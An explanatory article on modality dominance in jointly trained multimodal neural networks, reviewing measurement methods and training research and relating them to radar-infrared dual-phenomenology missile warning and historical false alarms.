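# Modality dominance in jointly trained multimodal models, and what it means for radar-infrared missile warning

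## Two-sensor confirmation of a missile attack and models trained on both sensors

Missile warning means detecting ballistic missile launches and reporting them to commanders in time to act. The United States relies on two main kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and ground radars bounce radio waves off the missile or its warhead. Because the two depend on different physical effects, a disturbance that triggers one often does not trigger the other, so officers compare them before judging whether an attack is under way. The military calls this practice dual phenomenology, where a phenomenology is the physical effect that a sensor detects.

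A neural network could do part of the comparison. Engineers would train it on radar and infrared data together to output one number, the probability of an attack. An output of 95% would not necessarily mean that two sensors had confirmed the attack, because a network trained on two kinds of input at once can come to rely on one and barely learn from the other.

### Heat first, then the radar echo

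By 1948, U.S. government scientists were studying whether they could find and track missiles by the infrared signal of a launch, according to Richelson (2013) in *Space-Based Early Warning*. The satellites of the Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) do this from orbit. According to the U.S. Space Force's 2023 fact sheet, *Space Based Infrared System*, each high-orbit satellite carries a scanner that sweeps the Earth continuously and a second sensor that points at chosen areas and revisits them quickly. The satellites process signals on board and send down the events they detect. They also send the raw data, so anyone training a model on infrared scenes would have more than the detected events to work with.

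The bright plume that reveals the launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) lasts only while the engines burn. That takes three to five minutes, according to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025). *The "Golden Dome"*, a paper on space-based interceptors, gives about 170 seconds as typical for solid-fuel missiles. On a flight from North Korea to the continental United States, the warhead then coasts through space without a plume for another 20 to 30 minutes.

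A radar needs a line of sight, so it cannot detect a missile from a distant launch site until the missile climbs above the horizon. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* reports that in the early 1980s Soviet ground radars could detect warheads as they rose over the horizon, which left leaders as much as 15 minutes, and that Moscow added satellites in the hope of extending this to perhaps 30. Once an object is in view, a radar can measure it repeatedly. The U.S. Space Force's 2020 fact sheet *Upgraded Early Warning Radars* describes American radars with fixed antennas that steer their beams electronically in millionths of a second, so they can search the sky while tracking several objects. The system calculates launch and impact points from the tracks, and trained staff make a final check on whether a warning is valid.

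*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, written by two US senators after a run of false alarms, describes the order in which sensors would detect a Soviet attack (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). Satellites would report both land-based and submarine-launched missiles shortly after launch. Coastal radars would detect the submarine-launched missiles within minutes. The radars that watched for ICBMs would detect those several minutes later, out of a total flight of about half an hour. For the first part of an ICBM attack, then, the only evidence is the satellites' infrared data, and better processing cannot provide radar confirmation until the radars detect the missiles.

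The sensors are also less independent than the physics suggests. Aviation Week's *An Exclusive Look At Sbirs And Its Capabilities* (2015) notes that infrared satellites cue radars, so a satellite report can direct a radar to a particular patch of sky. The cue cannot create a radar echo, but it may make a crew more likely to interpret a doubtful one as a missile. That is an inference about how people behave under pressure, and the article gives no evidence for or against it.

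### Errors in one sensor, and errors behind both

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American ICBMs, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report false. According to a press article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the alarm was eventually explained by a satellite picking up sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds. Ground radar detected nothing, as expected, because sunlit cloud does not return the echo of a warhead. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov's main reason was that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles, and the lack of radar confirmation and his doubts about the satellites were additional reasons. People nevertheless often tell the story as a success for the second sensor.

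Radars also produce false reports. The same press article mentions an American radar that mistook the rising moon for a missile in 1960. Hart and Goldwater list a case from October 1979, when a radar at Mount Hebo, built to detect submarine-launched missiles, picked up an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false launch report. Neither object had a burning engine for an infrared satellite to detect.

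A second physical effect is good at exposing these errors. Other errors arise in the computers and communication lines that carry data from both sensors to the people who judge it. In November 1979 someone accidentally put simulated attack data into the computer system of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian warning command, and it appeared as a mass raid. On 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, then more. Bomber crews started their engines. The cause was a faulty chip in a device that prepared NORAD's outgoing messages. The chip randomly inserted 2s where the messages should have carried zeros for the number of missiles.

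Officers rejected the June report within minutes because, according to Hart and Goldwater, displays fed directly by the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real launch would produce, and different command posts were receiving reports of different attacks. If the command posts had received only NORAD's processed message, they could not have compared it with the direct sensor data. Afterwards, Strategic Air Command told its duty officer to make that comparison, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

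A model that merged radar and infrared data would sit in much the same place as that faulty device, between the sensors and the people. A trained network does not fail like a broken chip, and its errors could be far more plausible than random 2s. Still, of the four serious alarms that Hart and Goldwater count in 1979 and 1980, two came from faults downstream of the sensors. One of the others came from a radar error, and the last from a real Soviet training launch whose predicted impact area looked unusual.

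### What instruction 534-16 asks for

In 1980, officers assessed possible missile attacks in a series of conferences. Duty officers at four command posts first held a missile display conference, which ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data indicated a threat. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine conferences, plus 78 on detections of possible threats to North America. If the commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the President, but none had ever been held.

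A later official account is SI 534-16, an instruction dated 26 September 2011 from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research organization, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 through a freedom of information request. Hayes (2026) goes through it point by point in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*.

The instruction divides warning into three steps. Detection means distinguishing a launch or other event from background noise, such as solar glare or an aurora. Discrimination means using the event's location, direction and other characteristics to determine whether it threatens US interests. Notification means sending the results to command centers, which need to know who launched what, when and where. A control station in Colorado runs the SBIRS satellites and releases their strategic reports into the warning network.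 A NORAD unit then correlates the information on the event and advises the commander of NORAD, who assesses attacks on North America. Strategic Command makes the assessment if the responsible command cannot. The instruction requires strategic warning to be "unambiguous", but it also states that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

In the strict sense, dual phenomenology requires two sensor types based on different physical effects to each report an attack before it counts as confirmed. The passages that Hayes quotes instead use the term to define coverage, which is the system's ability to detect ICBM and submarine missile launches with both infrared and radar. Each sensor system is rated green if it covers at least 75% of the area it has to watch, yellow if it covers at least 25% but less than 75%, and red if it covers less than 25%. These ratings show where two reports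 would be possible, but not what a commander may conclude from one. Hart and Goldwater also stop short of stating a rule, calling the second sensor type an important cross-check on ambiguous data.

In *Bolt Out of the Blue* (War on the Rocks, 2018), Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley point out that a system that waits for several sensors to agree will report fewer real events, which is a reason to hesitate before making two-sensor confirmation an absolute rule. They are writing about detecting nuclear explosions, but the arithmetic is general. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two sensors detects 95% of real attacks and gives a false alarm in one case out of 1,000, and that their errors are independent. Requiring both reports cuts detection to about 90% and false alarms to one in a million. Accepting either report raises detection to 99.75% and roughly doubles the false alarms. The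 thousandfold drop in false alarms depends on the errors being independent, and most of it disappears if the same thing misleads both sensors or if a single piece of equipment generates both reports.

Theater warning, which covers shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad, instead accepts more false reports in exchange for speed. It also has a "two action release", which requires an operator to take two separate steps to send a message and is unrelated to two-sensor confirmation.

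It is uncertain how closely the 2011 text matches present practice. Hayes says that a newer instruction may have replaced it and that much of the equipment may have changed, but he maintains that the basic design still holds. He assumes that artificial intelligence now supplements the system but names no application, so it is unclear from his account whether a trained model combines radar with infrared anywhere in the chain. Official documents do mention combination within one modality. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, lists an element that merges observations from infrared satellites into reports of missile events and tracks. Such a report may draw on several satellites, but all of its data is infrared.

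### A network with two encoders

A very small network can illustrate what could happen when a model combines infrared and radar data. It has two modalities, or kinds of input: infrared images and radar returns. Each modality has its own encoder, the part of the network that turns raw data into features, which are numbers that capture whatever in the data helps with the task. The infrared encoder might produce a number that is high when a hot spot brightens and moves as a plume would, and the radar encoder might produce one that is high for an object on a ballistic path. The encoders learn these rules during training, which sets their adjustable numbers, called weights.

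Next comes fusion, the step that combines the modalities. In this network it is a weighted sum:

logit = (infrared weight × infrared feature) + (radar weight × radar feature)

The logit is the model's score before it is converted to a probability with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)). A logit of 0 means 50%, a logit of 3 about 95% and a logit of −3 about 5%. Because the logit is a sum of the encoders' contributions, it doesn't show how much each one contributed. The logit is 3 if radar and infrared contribute 1.5 each, but also if infrared contributes all 3 and radar nothing.

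The small network fuses its inputs late, near the decision, but designers can also fuse them earlier. Early fusion joins the raw data before any encoder. It works well for inputs that line up, such as two cameras on one mount, but suits missile warning poorly because satellite images and radar echoes differ in form and start arriving minutes apart. Intermediate fusion joins features inside the network and passes them through further layers. Those layers could in principle check whether the launch point calculated from a radar track matches the place where the plume appeared, which the small network cannot do. The officers of 1980 did something like late fusion by hand, except that they could still look at what each sensor had reported.

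Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For yes-or-no questions, engineers commonly use cross-entropy, which is −ln(p) for a real attack and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless event, where p is the model's estimated probability of an attack. A real attack scored at 95% adds about 0.05 to the loss, and one scored at 50% adds 0.69. A harmless event scored at 95% adds about 3, so confident mistakes increase the loss much more than uncertain answers do.

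The gradient measures how fast the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this with new examples, often many thousands of times. Suppose the example is a real attack, both features equal 2 and both fusion weights equal 0.1. The logit is 0.4 and the probability is 60%. For this loss, the gradient for each fusion weight is the error (0.60 − 1) times the feature it multiplies, or about −0.8. With a step size of 0.1, each weight rises to 0.18, which raises the logit to 0.72 and the probability to 67%. The same calculation continues backward into the encoders and adjusts the weights that produced the features.

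What each encoder learns depends on which output the loss is computed on. In separate training, each encoder has its own output and its own loss, so the loss penalizes a radar encoder that misses an attack even if the infrared images made the attack obvious. Joint training adjusts both encoders and the fusion step together to reduce the error of the combined output. This lets the encoders adapt to each other and learn patterns that appear only when the two modalities are combined. However, the joint loss contains no term for how well the radar encoder would do without the infrared one.

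## What modality dominance is and how it is measured

Modality dominance means that a trained model's output depends mostly on one modality although the other also carries usable information. A well-known case comes from visual question answering, where a network answers a written question about a picture. Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) recount in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning in Multi-modal Deep Neural Networks* that several research groups found such networks ignored the picture and answered from the wording of the question, because certain questions tend to have certain answers. In the small missile-warning network, dominance by infrared would mean that the logit changes with the infrared feature but hardly at all with the radar feature, even though the radar data could have improved the answer.

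The condition about usable information matters because if a radar had delivered only noise throughout the training data, a model that used only infrared would be working as it should. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnosing and Re-learning for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, found that methods for balancing two modalities lose their effect when they push training on an input that contains little useful information.

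### Informative inputs and under-trained encoders

Two other conditions often accompany dominance and are easy to confuse with it. One modality can be more informative than the other, which is a property of the data. An encoder can also be under-trained, meaning it learned less in joint training than it would have alone. Each of the three has occurred more or less by itself in published experiments.

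Du, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *On Uni-Modal Feature Learning in Supervised Multi-Modal Learning*, trained one network on the pictures and another on the audio of VGG-Sound, a set of video clips sorted into 309 kinds of sound. The audio network identified 45.2% of the test clips correctly and the picture network 23.2%. Averaging their predictions gave 46.1%. Audio was the more informative input, but the average gave both networks equal weight, and neither network had gone through joint training that could have held it back.

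Du and colleagues came close to isolating dominance in their work on UCF101, a set of videos showing 101 kinds of human action. An encoder trained on still images reached 77.1% accuracy, and one trained on optical flow, which records how points move between frames, reached 75.0%. They froze both encoders and trained a single linear layer on the two sets of features. When they split that layer into its image and motion parts and tested each, the image part reached 68.2% and the motion part only 52.9%. The encoders had not changed and the inputs were almost equally informative, but the layer had learned to use the images much better than the motion. It also did worse overall, at 84.4%, than a plain average of the two separate networks, at 86.8%. Neglect can therefore arise in the fusion step even when nothing is wrong with either encoder.

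Both encoders in a joint model can be under-trained without either input dominating. *MILES* (Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout, 2025) reports an example on CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 clips in which actors speak sentences with one of six emotions. Networks trained on one input alone recognized the emotion in 61.9% of cases from audio and 60.7% from video. In a joint model trained with a method that stops each encoder's training once it no longer improves, the audio part reached 57.7%, the video part 55.9% and the two together 71.6%. Both encoders had learned somewhat less than they could have, by similar amounts: 4.2 percentage points for audio and 4.8 for video.

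Researchers use several overlapping names for these problems. Wu and colleagues call training greedy when it produces models that rely on only one of the available modalities. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, describe a contest in which the network learns only the modalities that correlate best with their encoders' random starting weights. Du and colleagues use "modality laziness" for under-trained encoders. *Multiscale Adaptive Conflict-Balancing Model For Multimedia Deepfake Detection* (2025) uses "unimodal bias" for a tendency to rely too much on modalities that are easier or faster to learn. Showing that an encoder is under-trained does not by itself show what the model's output depends on.

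### The conditional utilization rate

Wu and colleagues measured reliance in networks with intermediate fusion. Each network has one branch per modality, two in total, each with its own encoder and output. The final prediction is the average of the two outputs. Fusion modules connect the branches at several depths. Each module averages both branches' features over the image and feeds the averages through a small network to compute a factor between 0 and 2 for every group of features. It then multiplies the features by these factors. This lets data from a depth camera, for example, strengthen or weaken features in the branch for colour video.

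The loss is the sum of the two outputs' errors. Training can therefore reduce the colour branch's error either by improving the colour encoder or by bringing more information across from the depth branch, and nothing in the loss favours improving the encoder.

To find out how much each branch depended on the other modality, Wu and colleagues cut the link after training. In every fusion module, they replaced the other branch's averages for the current example with their mean over the whole training set. That mean is the same for every example, so it carries no information about the particular gesture or object in view. They then compared the branch's test accuracy with and without the link:

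utilization of depth given colour = (colour branch's accuracy with the link − its accuracy with the link cut) / its accuracy with the link

This is the conditional utilization rate, the relative loss of accuracy when a model can no longer use one modality in addition to the other. In the paper's notation, u(m₁|m₀) = [A(f₀) − A(f₀′)] / A(f₀), where f₀ is the branch for modality m₀, f₀′ is the same branch after the cut, and A is accuracy. Every network has two rates because the link carries information both ways.

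In an invented example, a radar branch classifies 90% of test cases correctly with its link to infrared and 45% without it. The utilization rate of infrared given radar is then (90 − 45) / 90 = 0.5, meaning that half of the radar branch's score came from infrared data. If the infrared branch scores 92% with its link to radar and 91% without it, the utilization rate of radar given infrared is about 0.01.

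Wu and colleagues found much the same pattern in a network trained to recognize hand gestures from colour video and depth video, which records distance from the camera. The colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without depth (a rate of 0.63 for depth given colour), while the depth branch lost only 1% without colour (a rate of 0.01 for colour given depth). The average of the two branches' outputs therefore largely reflected the depth camera, because both branches relied on it.

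The rate depends on how the network was trained as well as on its data. *MIND* (2025) applies it to networks that combine health records with chest X-rays. Giving one modality a much larger weight in training raised that modality's rate and lowered the other's.

### Repeated runs, and the same input twice

A single lopsided network could be a fluke, so Wu and colleagues trained many networks on three tasks: recognizing handwritten digits from a coloured image and a grey one, recognizing 3D objects from a front view and a rear view, and the gesture task. They varied the learning rate, or step size, and the random starting weights. The accuracies in the table come from a separate set of networks, three for each method.

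| Task | Runs | Average difference between the two utilization rates | Accuracy of the better input alone | Accuracy after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured and grey digits | 80 | about 0.3 | 99.1% | 45.3% |
| 3D objects, front and rear | 27 | about 0.1 | 89.3% | 90.1% |
| Gestures, colour and depth | 60 | about 0.4 | 77.6% | 79.8% |

On every task, many individual networks were strongly lopsided. The 3D objects are the most instructive case because the two views were almost equally informative. A network trained on the front view alone reached 89% and one trained on the rear view alone reached 88%, yet the rates differed by 0.1 on average. The learning rates for the digits ran from 0.00001 to 1, so the averages probably include some badly trained networks that no engineer would keep.

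As a control, Wu and colleagues fed networks the same input twice, for example two identical grey images of a digit, so that neither copy could be more informative or easier to learn. Single networks still came to favour one copy, but the favoured copy varied from run to run, and the differences averaged about zero. With two different inputs, the average moved away from zero. It seems that training tends to favour one input even when the two are identical, and that differences between the inputs only affect which one is more likely to be favoured. This evidence comes from small classification networks, but if we can infer from it that the same happens in missile warning, a model might not use two sensors equally even if they were equally good.

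Wu and colleagues explain these results with their greedy learner hypothesis: the network relies on the modality from which it can learn fastest and does not go on to learn the others. To test this, they tracked each modality's learning speed, measured as the size of the training updates to the parts of the network that carry it, relative to the size of the weights in those parts. Differences in learning speed were distributed across the runs much like differences in utilization. This shows that speed and reliance are correlated, but not that speed is the cause. The team's rebalancing algorithm provides better evidence of causation, because evening out the speeds also made utilization more even.

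They also found that a common way to keep a network simple, adding a penalty on the size of its weights to the loss, made the imbalance worse. On the 3D objects, the team tried ten strengths of one such penalty, with three runs at each, and the gap between the utilization rates grew as the penalty pushed more weights to nearly zero. A plausible reason is that using one route to the answer incurs a smaller penalty than using two.

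### When a lopsided model is still accurate

The joint model fell to 45% on the digits, against 99% for grey images alone, because of the way the data were built. In the training set, each digit nearly always came in its own colour, so a network could learn to read the colour instead of the shape. In the test data, colour had little connection with the digit. A network trained only on the coloured images reached 41%, which suggests that the joint network made little use of the grey images.

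The failure was obvious only because the test data broke the link between colour and digit. On new data that kept the link, the joint network would presumably have scored very well, and its accuracy would not have shown that it depended on colour.

On the gesture task, conventionally trained models relied even more unevenly on their inputs, on average, than the digit models did, but they reached 79.8% accuracy, against 77.6% for the better input alone. With weights pretrained on a large video collection, the figures were 83.2% and 79.0%. The margin without pretraining is small, about 11 of the 482 test clips. Even so, a model can depend mostly on one input and still benefit from the other. Wang and colleagues reported in 2020 that action-recognition networks trained on images and sound did worse than networks trained on images alone. Checking for such a loss would have missed the dominance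 in the gesture models, because they did better with both inputs than with one.

### Testing each encoder by itself

Another way to look for neglect is to test an encoder taken from a jointly trained model. Du and colleagues did this by linear probing. They froze the encoder, trained a new linear classifier on its features and measured the classifier's accuracy. They then compared this with the accuracy they got from an encoder of the same design trained alone. The table gives their test accuracies for separate training and for joint training with three kinds of fusion step.

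| Training | VGG-Sound, pictures | VGG-Sound, audio | UCF101, still images | UCF101, motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each encoder alone | 23.2% | 45.2% | 77.1% | 75.0% |
| Joint, linear fusion | 15.6% | 43.4% | 75.7% | 48.1% |
| Joint, small fusion network | 14.5% | 40.0% | 75.7% | 51.9% |
| Joint, attention fusion | 13.3% | 44.0% | 74.8% | 7.7% |

Every jointly trained encoder did worse than its counterpart trained alone. On UCF101, the image encoders lost only one or two points, while the motion encoders lost at least 23. With attention fusion, which lets the network compute how much weight each feature gets, the motion encoder learned almost nothing. Yet motion alone had been nearly as informative as still images. On VGG-Sound, the encoder for the weaker input lost more, so those two columns alone might suggest that relying more on audio was justified.

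Changing the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into training steps, did not solve the problem. Du and colleagues tried six optimizers on VGG-Sound. The picture encoder's accuracy ranged from 13.6% to 19.7%, below the 23.2% it reached when trained alone. With the optimizer that produced the best picture encoder, the whole model's accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 49.5% for the best of the six.

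Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on CREMA-D in *BalanceBenchmark*, which evaluates methods for correcting imbalance. Their conventional joint model reached 65.5%, ahead of the networks trained on audio alone (59.4%) and video alone (58.1%). But when they tested the audio and video parts of the joint model separately, each did worse than the network trained on that input alone, and the gap was larger for video.

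Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout measured each part in their own experiments on the same clips. After conventional joint training, the audio part reached 58.2%, against 61.9% for audio trained alone. The video part reached 26.6%, against 60.7% for video trained alone. The whole model reached 62.6%, barely better than audio trained alone. The two teams prepared and tuned their models differently, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but in both sets of experiments joint training hurt video more than audio.

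Guerra-Manzanares and Shamout also redefine the utilization rate for networks with a single fused output. They compare the whole model's accuracy with that of each part's own classifier, called a head. For their CREMA-D model, this gives audio a rate of (62.6 − 26.6) / 62.6, or about 0.58, and video a rate of (62.6 − 58.2) / 62.6, or about 0.07. The change makes the rate easy to compute during training, but it also mixes two of the conditions, because a badly trained video encoder now automatically raises the rate for audio.

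A head may also extract less from an encoder's features than the fusion layer does. On LUMA, a dataset that pairs pictures with spoken labels, a conventionally trained model scored 98.2%, while its audio head scored 71.0% and its picture head 29.8%. The gap could arise because the two inputs were very informative in combination or because the heads extracted too little from the features.

Encoder tests cannot detect neglect that arises in the fusion step. On UCF101, the frozen encoders would have passed with 77.1% and 75.0%, but the layer above them got only 52.9% out of the motion features. Encoder tests also miss patterns that exist only across modalities. Du and colleagues built an artificial data set in which the correct label depended on whether the two inputs were similar. Networks that received one input were right about 51% of the time, no better than guessing, while a network that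 received both was right 92% of the time. They found a milder form of this effect in ten categories of Kinetics-400, a large set of human-action videos. Audio alone identified 1% of those clips and pictures alone 46.1%, but a jointly trained model identified 54.7%. They chose the ten categories because joint training did well on them, so the result shows that an encoder that does very poorly alone can still contribute to the answer, but not how often this happens.

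### What the measures miss when inputs are redundant

Two inputs are redundant to the extent that they carry the same information about the answer. Missile warning is designed with a good deal of redundancy, since radar and infrared are both supposed to detect the same attack. A utilization rate near zero for radar could therefore mean either that the network learned nothing from radar, or that it learned to use radar well but gained nothing from it because the infrared data already gave the answer.

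To see the problem in the small network, suppose that in version A the infrared encoder adds 2 to the logit when its data point to an attack and −2 when they do not, while the radar encoder adds 1 or −1. In version B the values are swapped. When both sensors point to the same answer (a concordant case), each version produces a logit of 3 or −3. If all the test cases are concordant and both sensors are always right, both versions score 100%. Removing either contribution leaves the logit on the correct side of zero, so accuracy does not fall and every utilization rate is zero. Each encoder also passes when tested alone.

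In a discordant case where infrared points to an attack and radar does not, Version A adds 2 and −1 and gives a 73% probability of attack, while Version B adds 1 and −2 and gives 27%. Version A therefore indicates a probable attack and Version B a probable false alarm, although we could not distinguish them by any accuracy figure.

The utilization rate can still be useful on redundant data. In Wu and colleagues' control with identical inputs, it revealed networks that relied unevenly on their two branches, because one branch had learned too little to work once they cut it off from the other. The rate can detect such severe neglect, but not which input prevails when both branches work well alone.

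*BalanceBenchmark* uses a different score, based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. With two modalities, each one's share is the average of the accuracy it adds on its own and the accuracy it adds to the other. If v is accuracy, modality 1's share is ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1 and 2) − v(2)], and modality 2's is calculated the same way. The imbalance is the difference between the shares, which simplifies to v(1) − v(2), the model's accuracy with only modality 1 minus its accuracy with only modality 2. Versions A and B would both score zero, which means perfect balance. A score of zero is also not always worth pursuing. When Xu and colleagues tuned methods on CREMA-D to make the shares increasingly even, accuracy rose at first and then fell, in some cases below that of the uncorrected model. They attribute the fall to undervaluing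 the input that carries more information.

Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, object to accuracy-based measures in general, because a drop in accuracy after an input is removed does not show whether that input was informative by itself or only in combination with the other. They divide the information that two inputs carry about the model's output into four parts: what only input 1 provides (U₁), what only input 2 provides (U₂), what both provide (redundant) and what only the combination provides (synergistic). Redundancy is therefore measured separately. Input 1's contribution is its share of the unique information, U₁ / (U₁ + U₂). But this score is undefined when the two inputs are identical, the case where accuracy-based measures are weakest, because neither input has any unique information and the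 fraction becomes 0 / 0.

The combined contribution of all inputs can mislead even when the inputs are not completely redundant. *Merit* (2026) reports on a model that decodes a listener's attention from brain recordings. Adding data on behaviour raised accuracy from 69% to 82% and the combined contribution from 0.40 to 0.54, but the contribution of the brain recordings alone fell from 0.40 to 0.22. Someone who checked only the total would have missed this fall and concluded that the model was making better use of its data. The fall does not prove that the model neglected the brain recordings, since the behavioural data may have supplied some of the same information.

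Measuring changes in the score avoids part of the problem. *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion* (2026) removes one modality and records how far the logits move, whether or not the final answer changes. In version A, removing infrared would shift the logit by 2 and removing radar would shift it by 1, so the dependence on infrared would show up even when the inputs agree. The result still depends on what replaces the missing input. In a network with further layers after fusion, contributions do not simply add up, and the shift in ordinary cases may poorly predict what happens when the inputs conflict.

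The most direct test is to give a model evidence in one modality that contradicts the evidence in another. *Tri-PvP* (2026) does this with large models that accept text, images and audio. It also trains simple classifiers on the models' internal features to detect the bias toward one modality. In one model the bias was almost fully detectable within the first few layers, and in another it grew stronger through the middle and later layers. A similar test for a warning model would need many cases in which the sensors disagree, like the Soviet false alarm of 1983, and someone would have to decide the right output for each.

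## Why joint training neglects one input

Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2020) found in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?* that training a network on two inputs often gives worse results than training it on only one of them. The two-input network ought to do at least as well, because if the second input were useless, training could set its fusion weights to zero and leave a working one-input network.

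The study used about 240,000 of the Kinetics-400 videos of human actions for training and 20,000 for testing. Colour images, optical flow and sound each had their own encoder, and the joint networks fused the features late.

| Inputs to the joint network | Accuracy after joint training | Best single input | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (images) | −1.2 |
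| Images and optical flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (images) | −1.3 |
| Optical flow and sound | 58.3% | 62.1% (optical flow) | −3.8 |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (images) | −2.6 |

Optical flow alone reached 62.1%, compared with only 19.7% for sound, yet adding flow to the images lowered accuracy slightly more than adding sound did. A poor input therefore does not explain the drop, and neither does the choice of optimizer. With the popular Adam optimizer, the image network scored 69.3% and the joint network of images and sound scored 66.4%.

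Joint training sometimes does better than training on one input. Wang and colleagues tested networks on mini-AudioSet, a collection of videos labelled with 418 kinds of sound. The joint network had a mean average precision of 36.5, against 29.1 for sound alone and 22.1 for images alone. This score is higher when a model ranks the right labels above the wrong ones. Some tasks, such as checking whether a soundtrack is in time with its video, need both inputs, so there is no one-input network for comparison.

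### Inputs that overfit at different rates

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, or learning patterns in the training examples that do not hold for new ones. The joint networks were almost always more accurate than the best one-input networks on the training clips, but less accurate on the test clips. A network for images and sound also has nearly twice as many weights as one for images alone, which gives it more capacity to memorize the training clips.

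The usual remedies for overfitting helped little. Dropout, which randomly switches off features during training, brought the network for images and sound to 72.9%, and joining the features at an earlier layer brought it to 72.8%. Both are barely above the 72.6% for images alone. Training each encoder separately and then fine-tuning the whole network gave 71.7%, and stopping training early gave 71.3%.

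Early stopping failed because the sound network overfit the most and the image network the least, so no single stopping point suited both. Training long enough for the image encoder gave the sound encoder time to memorize its clips, while stopping sooner left the image encoder undertrained. The same problem can affect any pair of sensors.

To put a number on this, Wang and colleagues defined overfitting as the gap between the loss on held-out examples and the loss on the training examples. They then compared two points in training:

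overfitting-to-generalization ratio = growth of the gap / fall in the held-out loss

A low ratio means that most of what the network learned during that period of training also works on new data. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten passes through the training data lower an infrared network's held-out loss by 0.4 and widen its gap by 0.2. Over the same passes, a radar network's held-out loss falls by 0.2 and its gap widens by 0.4. Dividing the increase in the gap by the drop in held-out loss gives a ratio of 0.5 for infrared and 2 for radar.

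Their correction, Gradient-Blending, gives each encoder its own output and loss, keeps the joint loss, and trains on a weighted sum of them all. Each loss's weight is proportional to G / O², where G is the fall in held-out loss and O is the growth of the gap between training and held-out loss, both measured in a trial run. If overfitting is uncorrelated across the outputs, these weights minimize the expected square of O / G for the combined training step. In the invented example, infrared gets 0.4 / 0.2² = 10 and radar gets 0.2 / 0.4² = 1.25, so the infrared loss counts eight times as much as the radar loss.

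On Kinetics, the method gave a weight of 0.63 to the image-only loss, 0.36 to the joint loss and only 0.014 to the sound-only loss. Accuracy rose to 74.7%, or 75.8% when Wang and colleagues recalculated the weights during training. Equal weights gave 70.8%, which was worse than ordinary joint training. On a set of sports videos, the method gained only 0.1 points over images alone.

Gradient-Blending gave the audio loss a weight of only 0.014 because it favours whichever loss most improves performance on new data, rather than trying to balance the two inputs. Audio still helped, mostly with actions such as clapping and laughing, because its encoder continued to learn through the joint loss. Methods that rebalance the encoders' gradients, by contrast, deliberately favour the neglected input.

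Overfitting can explain why a joint network does worse on new data than a network trained on the best single input, but it does not directly explain why networks that do better with both inputs still neglect one, as the gesture networks did when they relied mainly on the depth camera. For those cases, it helps to look at the gradient each encoder receives.

### One error for both encoders

Wei, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning*, trained a joint network on the pictures and sound of VGG-Sound. The joint network was more accurate than networks trained on either input alone. But like Du and colleagues, they found by linear probing that both of its encoders did worse than encoders trained alone. The gap was larger for the picture encoder, which was behind throughout training.

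They explain this with the formula for the gradient. In the small missile-warning network, the logit is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the infrared and radar features and w₁ and w₂ their fusion weights. Let p be the model's probability of an attack, and let y be 1 for a real attack and 0 for a harmless event. The gradients of the cross-entropy loss are then:

- infrared fusion weight: (p − y) × f₁
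- radar fusion weight: (p − y) × f₂
- infrared encoder: (p − y) × w₁ × (change in f₁ per unit change in an encoder weight)
- radar encoder: (p − y) × w₂ × (change in f₂ per unit change in an encoder weight)

The error of the combined prediction, p − y, multiplies all four gradients. Infrared affects the radar gradients only through this error, since their other factors depend on radar alone. Wei and colleagues derive the same result for any number of inputs and classes.

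Suppose that infrared contributes 5 to the logit for a real attack and radar contributes −0.4, so radar counts slightly against an attack. The logit is 4.6, the model gives a probability of 99%, and the error is −0.01. A radar network trained alone would give this attack a probability of 40% and have an error of −0.6. All else being equal, its encoder would receive a correction about 60 times larger.

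The same thing happens when both inputs are right. Let every attack produce an infrared feature of 2 and a radar feature of 1, and let every harmless event produce −2 and −1. Keep the encoders fixed, start both fusion weights at zero and train only those weights. Because the two weights share the same error, the infrared weight always grows by twice as much as the radar weight. If the radar weight has reached a, the infrared weight is 2a, and

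logit = (2a × 2) + (a × 1) = 4a + a = 5a

Infrared therefore supplies 80% of the logit at every point in training. When the logit reaches 4.6, a is 0.92 and the model is 99% confident. Infrared contributes 3.68 of the logit, which would give about 97.5% confidence by itself, while radar contributes 0.92, which would give only about 72%.

With a step size of 0.1, reaching this point takes about 200 steps. By then the error has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.01, and each further step is about a fiftieth the size of the first. After 1,000 steps, radar's contribution alone would still give only about 78%, compared with about 99% for a radar weight trained by itself for the same number of steps.

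Infrared dominated in this example because its encoder produced larger numbers, even though either feature alone identifies every attack. A similar difference in scale might partly explain why Du and colleagues' linear layer neglected motion on UCF101, though that is a guess.

If the encoders learn too, the radar encoder's gradient also includes the radar fusion weight as a factor. That weight is half the infrared one here, so the radar encoder would get smaller corrections even if both features responded equally to changes in their encoders. The radar encoder would then improve more slowly, and training would tend to increase its fusion weight less.

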